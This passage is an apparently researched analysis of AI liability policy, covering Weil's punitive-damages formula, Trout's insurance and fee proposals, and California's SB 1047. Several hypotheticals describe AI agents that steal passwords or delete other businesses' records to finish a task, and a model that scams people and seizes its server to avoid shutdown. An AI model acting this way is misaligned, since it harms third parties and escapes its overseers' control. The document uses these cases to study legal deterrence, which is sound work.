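- *N* is the total uninsurable harm to expect from the company's conduct: the size of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability, all added together. It has nothing to do with Hanson's *N*.
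- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm to expect from the company's conduct, so *C*ₚ / *C*ₜ is the plaintiff's share.
- *E*ₚ is an elasticity. It measures how far the uninsurable risk falls when the company takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
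- *E*ₐ is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Weil emphasizes elasticity, and the example of the hospital's billing agent can show why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's developer should have expected $1 billion of uninsurable harm and $20 million of ordinary damage, half from stolen passwords and half from wrong invoices. Precautions against password theft reduce the uninsurable risk in proportion, because an agent that breaks into systems to finish a task might do the same somewhere far more dangerous. Precautions against wrong invoices don't reduce that risk, so the elasticities are 1 for password theft and 0 for wrong invoices, with an average of 0.5. A hospital that lost $5 million through a stolen password would receive $1 billion × 5/20 × 1/0.5, or $500 million, in punitive damages. A hospital that lost the same amount through wrong invoices would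 receive no punitive damages.

*N* is the hardest number to estimate. Weil wants the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the company trained or deployed the system, given what the company knew or should have known. He suggests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. The total would be a lower bound, because evaluators will miss some possibilities. The accident can help them decide what to examine, but Weil doesn't want it to change their probabilities, since the company didn't know about it when it made its decision.

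In almost every US state, relatives can sue over a death only for their own losses, not for what the dead person lost. Weil told Filan that a strictly logical court would therefore value a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would do this, but he would like legislatures to fix the rule.

### An invented example

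Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each, and the company can pay at most $100 billion. In this invented example, the public's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $0.1 billion. The company has no financial reason to prevent the remaining $9.9 billion of expected harm.

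Suppose the model also has a 10 per cent chance of a related near miss that does $50 million of damage to a single plaintiff. For the company to expect to pay the missing $9.9 billion, a court would have to award $99 billion in punitive damages for the near miss. The company could barely afford that. If the near miss had only a 1 per cent chance, the award would have to be $990 billion, nearly ten times what the company has. Because the company could pay at most $100 billion, the near miss would add only about $1 billion to its expected costs.

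Weil's scheme therefore has the same limit as ordinary compensation. With these numbers, it can make the company bear the full risk only if the near miss is at least 9.9 per cent likely.

Weil's post is also ambiguous about *C*ₜ. He defines it as expected harm, which in the example is 10 per cent of $50 million, or $5 million. The plaintiff's harm of $50 million is ten times that, and with only one kind of near miss the elasticities cancel out, so the formula gives the correct award of $99 billion. But Weil also says that finding *C*ₜ is a matter of estimating the compensable harm "the system has actually done". That would make *C*ₜ $50 million and the award only $9.9 billion. Since the near miss has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the company would then expect to pay about $1 billion, a tenth of what it should. A statute that used the formula would have to make clear that *C*ₜ means expected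 harm.

### Malice, recklessness and the ratio

The $99 billion award is 1,980 times the plaintiff's $50 million in compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution's due process clause. Nine times $50 million is $450 million, less than half a per cent of $99 billion. The Court does allow judges to consider potential harm to the plaintiff, but nearly all of the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on other people.

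Weil thinks a statute might solve the constitutional problem. He told Filan that the Court is concerned with whether defendants had fair notice of the penalty, and that legislation would give AI companies that notice. But the Court also objects to punishment out of proportion to the wrong, and giving notice wouldn't make a punishment proportionate.

Another obstacle is that state law usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil wants developers to pay them even when they took every known precaution and so were neither malicious nor reckless. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. In his view, courts could apply strict liability to AI without changing the law on anything else, but they could not drop the malice requirement for AI alone. The punitive part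 of his plan is therefore much harder to achieve.

Weil relies on an economic theory of punitive damages developed by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued that damages should be larger when a wrongdoer is likely to escape liability, whether or not the wrongdoer acted with malice. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, that victim should receive damages of ten times the harm. Courts haven't adopted this theory in the decades since, and Weil told Filan not to expect courts to follow his advice either, as Polinsky and Shavell are "much more prestigious people than I am".

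Part of the reason may be that many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and disapproval seems unfair to a company that did nothing careless. When Filan asked about parallels in criminal law, Weil mentioned attempted murder, which brings a longer sentence than assault even if the victim's injuries are the same. This comparison doesn't help him much, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill.

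Weil therefore expects more from legislatures, which can abolish the malice requirement. The Harvard College notice for his February 2026 talk still listed punitive damages for uninsurable risks as part of his framework.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil described two kinds of AI system that might cause a near miss. One has no goal beyond its immediate task, like the system in his drug trial example, and no reason to keep people from later discovering what it did. The other has larger goals but fails to achieve them. It might scam people online to gain resources and take over the server it runs on before somebody shuts it down.

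Filan worried that the most capable systems would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that he didn't need many near misses, and in principle didn't need any, provided that companies thought one was likely to come before a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that capable systems can misbehave in ways that people notice, though it doesn't show that every dangerous system will. Weil admitted that if some catastrophes have no associated near misses, his scheme wouldn't deter them and governments would need other tools. He told a commenter it wasn't clear to him that any politically viable policy would do much about those risks.

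Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it, and it is why he emphasizes elasticity so strongly. His formula offers some protection, because if a company halves the chance of near misses without reducing the chance of catastrophe, the punitive damages for each remaining near miss double.

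That protection fails once the award exceeds what the company can pay. In the invented example, halving the chance of a near miss from 10 to 5 per cent would raise the award to $198 billion, but the company would pay no more than $100 billion. Its expected payment would fall from $9.9 billion to $5 billion, although its model would be just as dangerous. If it eliminated near misses, it would pay no punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges.

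The same limit weakens his answer to the complaint that juries will make bad estimates. He expects each side to bring experts who disagree about the risk, and he notes that juries already put a price on pain and suffering. He thinks errors are tolerable if juries overestimate as much as they underestimate, because companies respond to the average award they expect. But if half of juries awarded $20 billion and half awarded $178 billion, the average award would be the correct $99 billion, while a company with $100 billion would pay only $60 billion on average.

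Weil would require developers to carry insurance before training as well as before deployment. The insurance would give plaintiffs more to collect and would restrain developers that don't expect near misses, but a $10 billion policy would cover only about 1% of a $990 billion award.

### Trout's nuclear model

Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed a different approach in two 2024 papers. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he doubted that Weil's punitive damages were constitutional and thought that suitable near misses might be hard to find. He expected courts' estimates to vary wildly, and feared that companies would find it less risky to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

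Unlike Weil, Trout thought the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear plants was a good model for AI. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage under the Act, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The Act caps liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that this should get money to victims quickly, but that capping liability doesn't limit the harm an accident could do.

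*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar system for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, so the hospital in the earlier example would owe nothing. Trout thinks developers are usually in the best position to prevent these accidents. Making only one party liable would also reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on covering that party.

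Trout would cap the developer's liability. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so the law can improve on this by setting a cap well above the company's expected means and requiring insurance. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would just reduce AI development. In the invented example, a $200 billion cap with full insurance would raise expected liability from $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion, against an expected harm of $10 billion. The cap and insurance requirement are meant for catastrophes that can still be insured, and they would do little about the one in the example.

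Trout hopes that insurers will make developers safer in other ways. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and plant operators also inspect one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout also expects the most successful AI developers to be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium is a certain cost that they must pay before anything goes wrong, so it is harder to ignore than a possible lawsuit.

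### The state as insurer of last resort

For uninsurable risks, Trout proposed a compulsory government programme. Developers that used more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the losses from a disaster. In the invented example, a fee equal to the missing liability would be $9.9 billion. Because developers would pay in advance, the scheme wouldn't depend on a near miss or a jury. This contradicts Weil's statement that near-miss cases are the only way to make developers bear these costs.

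Under the Price-Anderson system, the government calculated each plant's fee from its maximum power output, so the fee gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had designed it. Trout wants the AI fee to reflect the actual risk. Somebody would have to estimate that risk in advance, and Weil doubts that anyone can.

Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to answer honestly will earn the most by doing the same.

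Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate would mean a lower fee. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without its own answers. A developer then couldn't reduce its fee by lying, but it could raise its competitors' fees by reporting a high risk. Trout would also fine companies that coordinated their answers and reward people who exposed them.

This method can get experts to say what they believe, but their estimates may still be wrong. If those estimates ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 in the invented example, the expected harm would range from $10 million to $10 billion. Trout admits that the method needs more testing. Even so, a developer would know the fee before it started training, whereas under Weil's scheme it would have to guess what a jury might decide years later.

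The programme would also put taxpayers at risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout replies that governments can't credibly promise to refuse disaster relief or let a critical industry collapse, so the public already carries this risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that a government that agrees in advance to help can demand premiums and security measures in return. It also notes that the Price-Anderson system has so far made the government a small profit, though one very large accident could wipe that out.

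### How much insurers can do

Trout later joined an AI insurance company, which he says didn't fund his next paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He had agreed with Weil that the main problem was AI companies taking too little care because they couldn't pay for the worst accidents, but in this paper he changed his mind. He now asked whether they could pay $20 billion, his estimate of the most that any company can insure. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and several start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now much larger.

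He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He thought that the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that one company's safety research also helps its competitors mattered at least as much. This is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but Weil is worried about losses hundreds of times larger, and even a company worth $3 trillion couldn't pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

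Trout's new proposal would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. A developer couldn't use its own insurance company. After talking to insurers, Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a non-profit mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive pool if they didn't. He expects a single specialised insurer to invest more in safety, since no rival could take advantage of its research.

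He also found a new reason to prefer strict liability. Under negligence, courts compare a company's precautions with those of its industry, so an insurer that covers every leading developer can save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer has to pay for accidents regardless of those standards.

Trout's history of insurance suggests that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they recognise and badly with those they overlook. Cyber insurers stayed profitable in 2017 despite the major WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but property insurers lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns.

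Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that some existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them, and they expect specialised AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But Trout notes that cyber insurers owe some of their success to excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes, so the comparison is more reassuring about ordinary AI accidents than about the catastrophic ones that worry Weil.

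Weil, who has since moved to the University of Houston, still wants compulsory insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026), Weil argued that such insurance would work better than letting developers choose private safety auditors, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, sees insurance as a reason to be cautious about strict liability. Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI, points out that many victims already have their own insurance. In the hospital example, the patient's health insurance may cover the treatment, and strict liability would make the developer's insurer cover the same injury. The developer would pass the cost on to its customers, so the public would in effect pay for both policies. Unless strict liability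 prevented enough accidents to justify the extra cost, it could leave the people it was supposed to protect worse off.

This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday AI accidents. It matters less for catastrophes, because people's own insurance wouldn't cover most of a $10 trillion loss either. Trout's 2025 proposal largely avoids the objection by requiring insurance only for catastrophes. The objection applies more to Weil's proposal, since he wants strict liability for ordinary accidents as well.

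### Who pays for the rest

None of these designs would make a developer with $100 billion pay for a $10 trillion disaster. They differ in when the developer pays and who bears the remaining loss.

| Design | What the developer pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compensation | Up to $100 billion after the disaster | Victims |
| Weil's punitive damages | Up to $100 billion, after a near miss if there is one | Victims |
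| Trout's capped liability on its own | Damages up to the cap, with an insurer's help | Victims, unless the government steps in |
| Trout's government programme | A fee of about $9.9 billion before training | Taxpayers |
| Joint liability, as described by Oxford Law Blogs | Up to $100 billion after the disaster | Other frontier developers until their money runs out, then victims |

Weil's scheme could pay victims amounts out of proportion to their harm. The plaintiff in the near miss would receive $99 billion for a $50 million injury. If the catastrophe happened instead, the families of a million dead people would share $100 billion, or $100,000 for each death. Weil accepts this mismatch because he wants punitive damages to deter companies, and he has suggested that some of the money might go to someone other than the plaintiff. Trout's government programme would do more for victims, except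 in the case of extinction, which he acknowledges a government couldn't pay for either. The fee would then work only as a tax.

Weil's proposal is hard to reconcile with the exoneration claim, because the more dangerous and uncontrollable a company's model is, the more the company would owe. Trout's cap gives critics a better example, because he responds to the risk of autonomous AI causing catastrophes in part by proposing a legal limit on what its developers have to pay. In exchange, they would face strict liability, compulsory insurance and a fee on every large training run. But AI companies would have a reason to lobby for the cap without the other requirements.

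## The duties California's SB 1047 would have placed on developers

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take specific precautions and let the state's Attorney General sue those that didn't, rather than making developers liable for every accident. Both houses passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

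### Which models and which harms

As passed by both houses, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. If computing became cheaper, a model of the same size could therefore no longer be covered.

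Legislators knew of no model that reached the bill's computing threshold when they debated it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, stated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that amount.

Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

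- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that, if a human had done it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence
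- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

For harm to count, the model had to cause or "materially enable" it. Harm didn't count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from other software if the model had made no material difference to that software. The accident with the hospital's billing agent, at $5 million, would be far too small to count.

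### What a developer had to do

The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out precautions that would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. It had to describe the tests and how they accounted for later changes to the model and for the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one. Senior staff had to make sure employees followed the protocol. The company had to publish a redacted version and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

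Each company would have written its own protocol. This would have let developers use methods unknown to legislators, but it would also have let them promise very little. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, summarised most of its safeguards in *newsom vetoes sb 1047* as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it".

The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly, which meant stopping its training and every copy under their control. People who publish models for anyone to download feared that early drafts would force them to build in a permanent off switch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would let developers put the switch in the hardware instead and would exempt modified copies held by others. The final text exempted all copies outside the developer's control. It didn't specify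 when a developer must shut a model down, but it required the developer to describe the conditions in its protocol and to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, said at the June hearing that such testing took less than ten weeks for the models of the time. He put the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, at most a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024).

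The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards against critical harm. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supported the bill, points out that tort law already expects reasonable care of everyone. The bill mainly added detail about what a careful AI developer does.

Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, to that model. The March version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also required developers to make harm traceable to "any user responsible", but the final text dropped those words. In practice, the duty would have made developers easier to sue successfully, because a plaintiff first has to prove whose model did the damage.

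The bill's strongest provision would have banned a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. A court applying the ban would have had to ask whether the company should have released the model at all, which Weil thought courts rarely do. A developer that had run every known test would still have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The ban would also have covered models that a company used only internally, which product liability doesn't cover.

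Judges would have decided how much risk was too much. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines unreasonable risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which gives little guidance. A judge could have weighed a model's benefits against its dangers and allowed a good deal of risk.

The remaining duties would have let outsiders check what developers were doing. From 2026, the bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement assessing the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol wouldn't prevent them. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. It also allowed employees to warn the state about a model they reasonably believed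 posed an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law.

### When the model acts without instructions

Much of SB 1047 dealt with misuse. In its findings, the California Legislature warned about AI that is "not properly subject to human controls", but the dangers it named were weapons that people might use AI to create. Several provisions would still have applied when no human intended harm.

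The most important kind of critical harm involves a model acting with limited human oversight, and it requires no malicious user. The March version of the bill covered a model that "autonomously engages" in criminal conduct, and the final version replaced this with a model acting "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The new wording would have been easier to prove, because the Attorney General would only have had to show that people weren't watching the model closely and wouldn't have needed a theory of machine autonomy. Somebody usually chooses to leave a system unsupervised. Khlaaf complained about OpenAI in 2026 that talk of rogue models hides such choices, but under SB 1047 the state would have had to prove the lack of supervision as part of its case.

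The comparison with human crime is less clear. The June version referred to a human "with the requisite mental state", but the final text omitted that phrase. The better reading of "if committed by a human" is that a judge should imagine a person who did the same things for the same apparent purpose. A developer could still argue that software has no intent and so never does what the criminal law forbids.

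The definition of a safety incident also covered misalignment. A developer would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have had to report the escape of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. These rules would have given the state a record of near misses. SB 1047 mainly required developers to disclose near misses, whereas Hanson and Weil wanted developers to pay heavily for them.

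The theft of a single password in a hospital might not meet this definition, since the developer could deny that the theft made a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a stronger example. It happened during an evaluation, and the bill exempted evaluations from its ban on dangerous use but not from its reporting duty.

Amendments also made the ban on release cover misalignment. The March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, prohibited release when "an individual" might use a model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, which didn't clearly cover a model that caused the harm itself. The final ban applied whenever a model might cause or enable critical harm.

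### An agent that does $600 million of damage

Suppose a developer spends $400 million on computing power to train a model and releases it in 2026 as an agent for office work. A company that processes insurance claims licenses the agent to clear a backlog. The agent finds a password to the systems of several hundred other businesses and deletes their records to free up storage for its task. Nobody told it to do this. No one is hurt, but the businesses lose $600 million.

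This would very probably be critical harm. The damage is above $500 million, the agent had little supervision, and a person who knowingly destroyed other people's data this way would be committing a crime in California. The Attorney General would sue the developer because it trained the model. The claims processor would have no duties under the bill unless it had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

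The Attorney General couldn't win just by showing that the agent deleted the records. To recover a civil penalty, the state would have to prove that the developer violated one of its duties and that the violation caused the damage. If the alleged violation was a lack of reasonable care, the California Legislature told courts to consider four things:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
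- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer couldn't avoid liability simply by doing what its competitors did. The list grew out of an earlier plan for model jury instructions. In March those instructions were for "actions brought by individuals injured" by a dangerous AI model, but by August the factors applied to lawsuits that only the Attorney General could bring.

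If testers had seen the agent use stolen passwords and managers had released it anyway, in breach of the company's protocol, the state would have a good case. The case would be much harder if the agent had passed the best tests available, because the Attorney General would have to rely on the ban and argue that the remaining risk was still unreasonable. Causation would be easy to prove, since the agent would have deleted nothing if it had not been released, but the state would need evidence of a risk that the tests had missed. If the state failed, the developer would owe nothing under the bill, whereas strict liability would make it pay in both cases.

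The bill capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation at 30 per cent. For a model trained with $400 million of computing power, the caps would be $40 million and $120 million. For a model that only just met the $100 million threshold, the cap for a first violation would be about $10 million, or 2 per cent of the $500 million minimum for damage to count as critical harm. The bill did not specify whether several violations that led to one accident would count as first and later violations.

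The penalty alone would therefore be a weak deterrent. But the Attorney General could also recover monetary damages, which the bill did not cap. If a court awarded the full $600 million in damages and the maximum penalty for a first violation, the developer would owe $640 million plus legal costs. The court could add punitive damages, but only under an existing California rule that requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil wanted legislatures to abolish this kind of requirement.

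The developer's licence might have required the claims processor to pay for any harm. SB 1047 would have voided that clause as far as it covered liability for violating the bill, but would not have affected a clause about ordinary negligence claims. The provision addressed the practice of shifting liability to business customers, which the Future of Life Institute later criticised.

A developer might also try to protect its money by putting the model in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts would have had to hold the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, but only if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery.

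The businesses that lost their records could not have sued under SB 1047 or forced the Attorney General to sue. The bill would have sent penalties to a state enforcement fund, but it failed to say who would receive damages. A court would probably have given them to the victims, because the June version had provided for "monetary damages to persons aggrieved" and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that damages were meant to redress the harm.

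Under SB 1047, victims would have kept their rights under other laws, including the right to sue for negligence. Proving a violation of the bill could have helped them, because California courts may presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. But the bill required no insurance and provided no way to collect more than a developer and its affiliates could pay, so it relied on prevention for the largest catastrophes.

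### Who wrote it and why

Wiener told the June hearing that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 to invite comments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill.

The first of these is linked to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the Center cited that statement and pointed to AI agents that could take hundreds of actions without human oversight. It also quoted METR's warning that developers needed to check whether new models could "replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm".

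The other sponsors talked more about corporate power. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, told the hearing that companies were racing to release powerful models and that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself. She said the bill would "clarify the duty of care for developers by building upon existing tort law". Economic Security California Action worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that other companies need. It supported rules against price discrimination, but the final text dropped them while keeping the plan for a public computing cluster.

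Wiener mostly spoke about weapons, damage above $500 million, and the failure to regulate social media in time. Loss of control was one of several reasons for the bill, though it was prominent in the official analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened that analysis with a letter in which AI company employees warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". They also warned about inequality and misinformation, and said that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The committee concluded that the bill would provide effective oversight in the face of a loss of control.

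The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted to remove the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and criminal conduct by AI, which it called "remarkably high". It also wanted independent auditors to check compliance because technology companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework". Legislators made audits compulsory but kept the minimum. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about losing control of AI, praised the bill and said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth".

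In a letter opposing the bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that developers would have to guard against "imagined threats of machines run amok". The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that industry leaders had themselves signed the statement on extinction. A trade group would have had little reason to ridicule warnings about uncontrollable AI if such warnings relieved companies of responsibility. One group's letter can't show how the rest of the industry saw the matter, but this group evidently thought the warnings would lead to duties for developers.

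### From ruling out danger to taking care

Under the March version, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called this a catch-22, because a company can't test a model it hasn't trained. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the company only had to determine *whether* it could rule out such a capability. If it couldn't, as the committee expected in most cases, it could still train the model with safeguards.

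By June the bill had renamed this finding a "limited duty exemption", and a developer could claim it by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model wasn't dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption because it made little sense to excuse some models from a law that presumed all models of that size to be risky. The bill still required a developer's protocol to give reasonable assurance that the company wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August the legislature changed this to a duty to take reasonable care.

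When nobody knows how to align a model, a developer may take every known precaution and still be unable to assure anyone that the model is safe. That developer would satisfy a duty of reasonable care but could fail a duty to give reasonable assurance. The amendment therefore moved the bill closer to the ordinary negligence law that Weil thought inadequate, though the bill did not fully adopt that standard because it also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

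| | March 2024 | June 2024 | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to show | It could rule out a hazardous capability, or it had safeguards | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care against unreasonable risk |
| Critical harm by a model acting on its own | $500 million of damage from autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human | Mass casualties or $500 million, from conduct that would be a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million, from conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
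| Maximum first penalty | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of computing cost, after harm or at imminent risk |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026 |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No criminal penalty |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, attributed several of the August changes to Anthropic, citing a TechCrunch report. The group said the Attorney General could previously sue for negligence before a catastrophe, but could now seek only an injunction (an order to change or stop what a company is doing), and only after a catastrophe.

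The final text of SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek an injunction for any violation, and a penalty before any harm occurred if the violation posed an imminent risk to public safety. Earlier versions, as the committees described them, put no such condition on the civil penalty, so the state lost the power to fine a careless developer whose model had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk. This concession mattered because a fine for careless preparation can come in time to prevent a catastrophe, while damages usually come afterwards. An injunction could still force a company to fix a bad protocol, but it wouldn't make the company pay for having written one.

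### The argument over other people's misuse

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) made the main objection to developer liability. It argued that responsibility should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer couldn't foresee or block every harmful use of its model. The head of a weather-forecasting company gave an example at the June hearing. An arsonist could use a forecast that helps farmers save water to find the driest day, and he feared he would be liable for the fire.

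His fear was exaggerated because, as he admitted, his model was too small for the bill to cover. The objection has more force for companies that publish their models. A developer's duties would have extended to many copies it no longer controlled, although the definition of those copies seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covered a copy fine-tuned by someone else only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted OpenAI's claim that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning on that many costs far less. The developer would still have had to plan for such changes in its protocol, but a court might have had trouble deciding who was responsible for the altered copy.

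Wiener answered that he had rejected strict liability, licensing and lawsuits by private individuals, though people had urged him to include all three. He called the bill's liability "dramatically narrower than existing liability today", because anyone can already sue a developer under tort law for harm of any size. When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those other lawsuits, Wiener said no. Developers therefore had some reason to doubt his reassurance, since the bill would have added a new kind of lawsuit to the ones they already faced.

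Wiener also understated when the Attorney General could sue, telling the hearing that it was "only if a catastrophic harm has happened". Neither the June version nor the final text contained that limit. The $500 million figure described the risks that developers had to guard against, but the penalty applied to a violation that caused any harm to people or property. The state could still have sued if the agent in the invented case had done $50 million of damage.

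The sponsors' side had a better answer, which was that the duties themselves were limited. A developer had to take only reasonable care and wasn't answerable for information that people could easily find elsewhere. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that judges would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have caused the harm without the developer's help. Wiener also pointed out that companies had promised similar safety testing at a summit in Seoul a month earlier, and he concluded that their real objection was to liability. This is plausible, since a company can voluntarily promise safety testing and still not want the state to sue when it breaks the promise.

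CalChamber also assumes that somebody meant to do harm. In a case of pure misalignment, such as the agent that deleted the records, there is no malicious user. The businesses would bear the loss unless they could recover it from the developer or the claims processor.

When CalChamber said that a developer "could not foresee" every use, it was writing about unpredictable customers. This is close to arguing that developers shouldn't be held liable because their models act unpredictably, but that argument would have given critics of control framing stronger evidence.

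### The veto

The bill had little trouble in the legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records votes of 32 to 1 in the Senate in May and 9 to 1 in the Assembly Judiciary Committee in July. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

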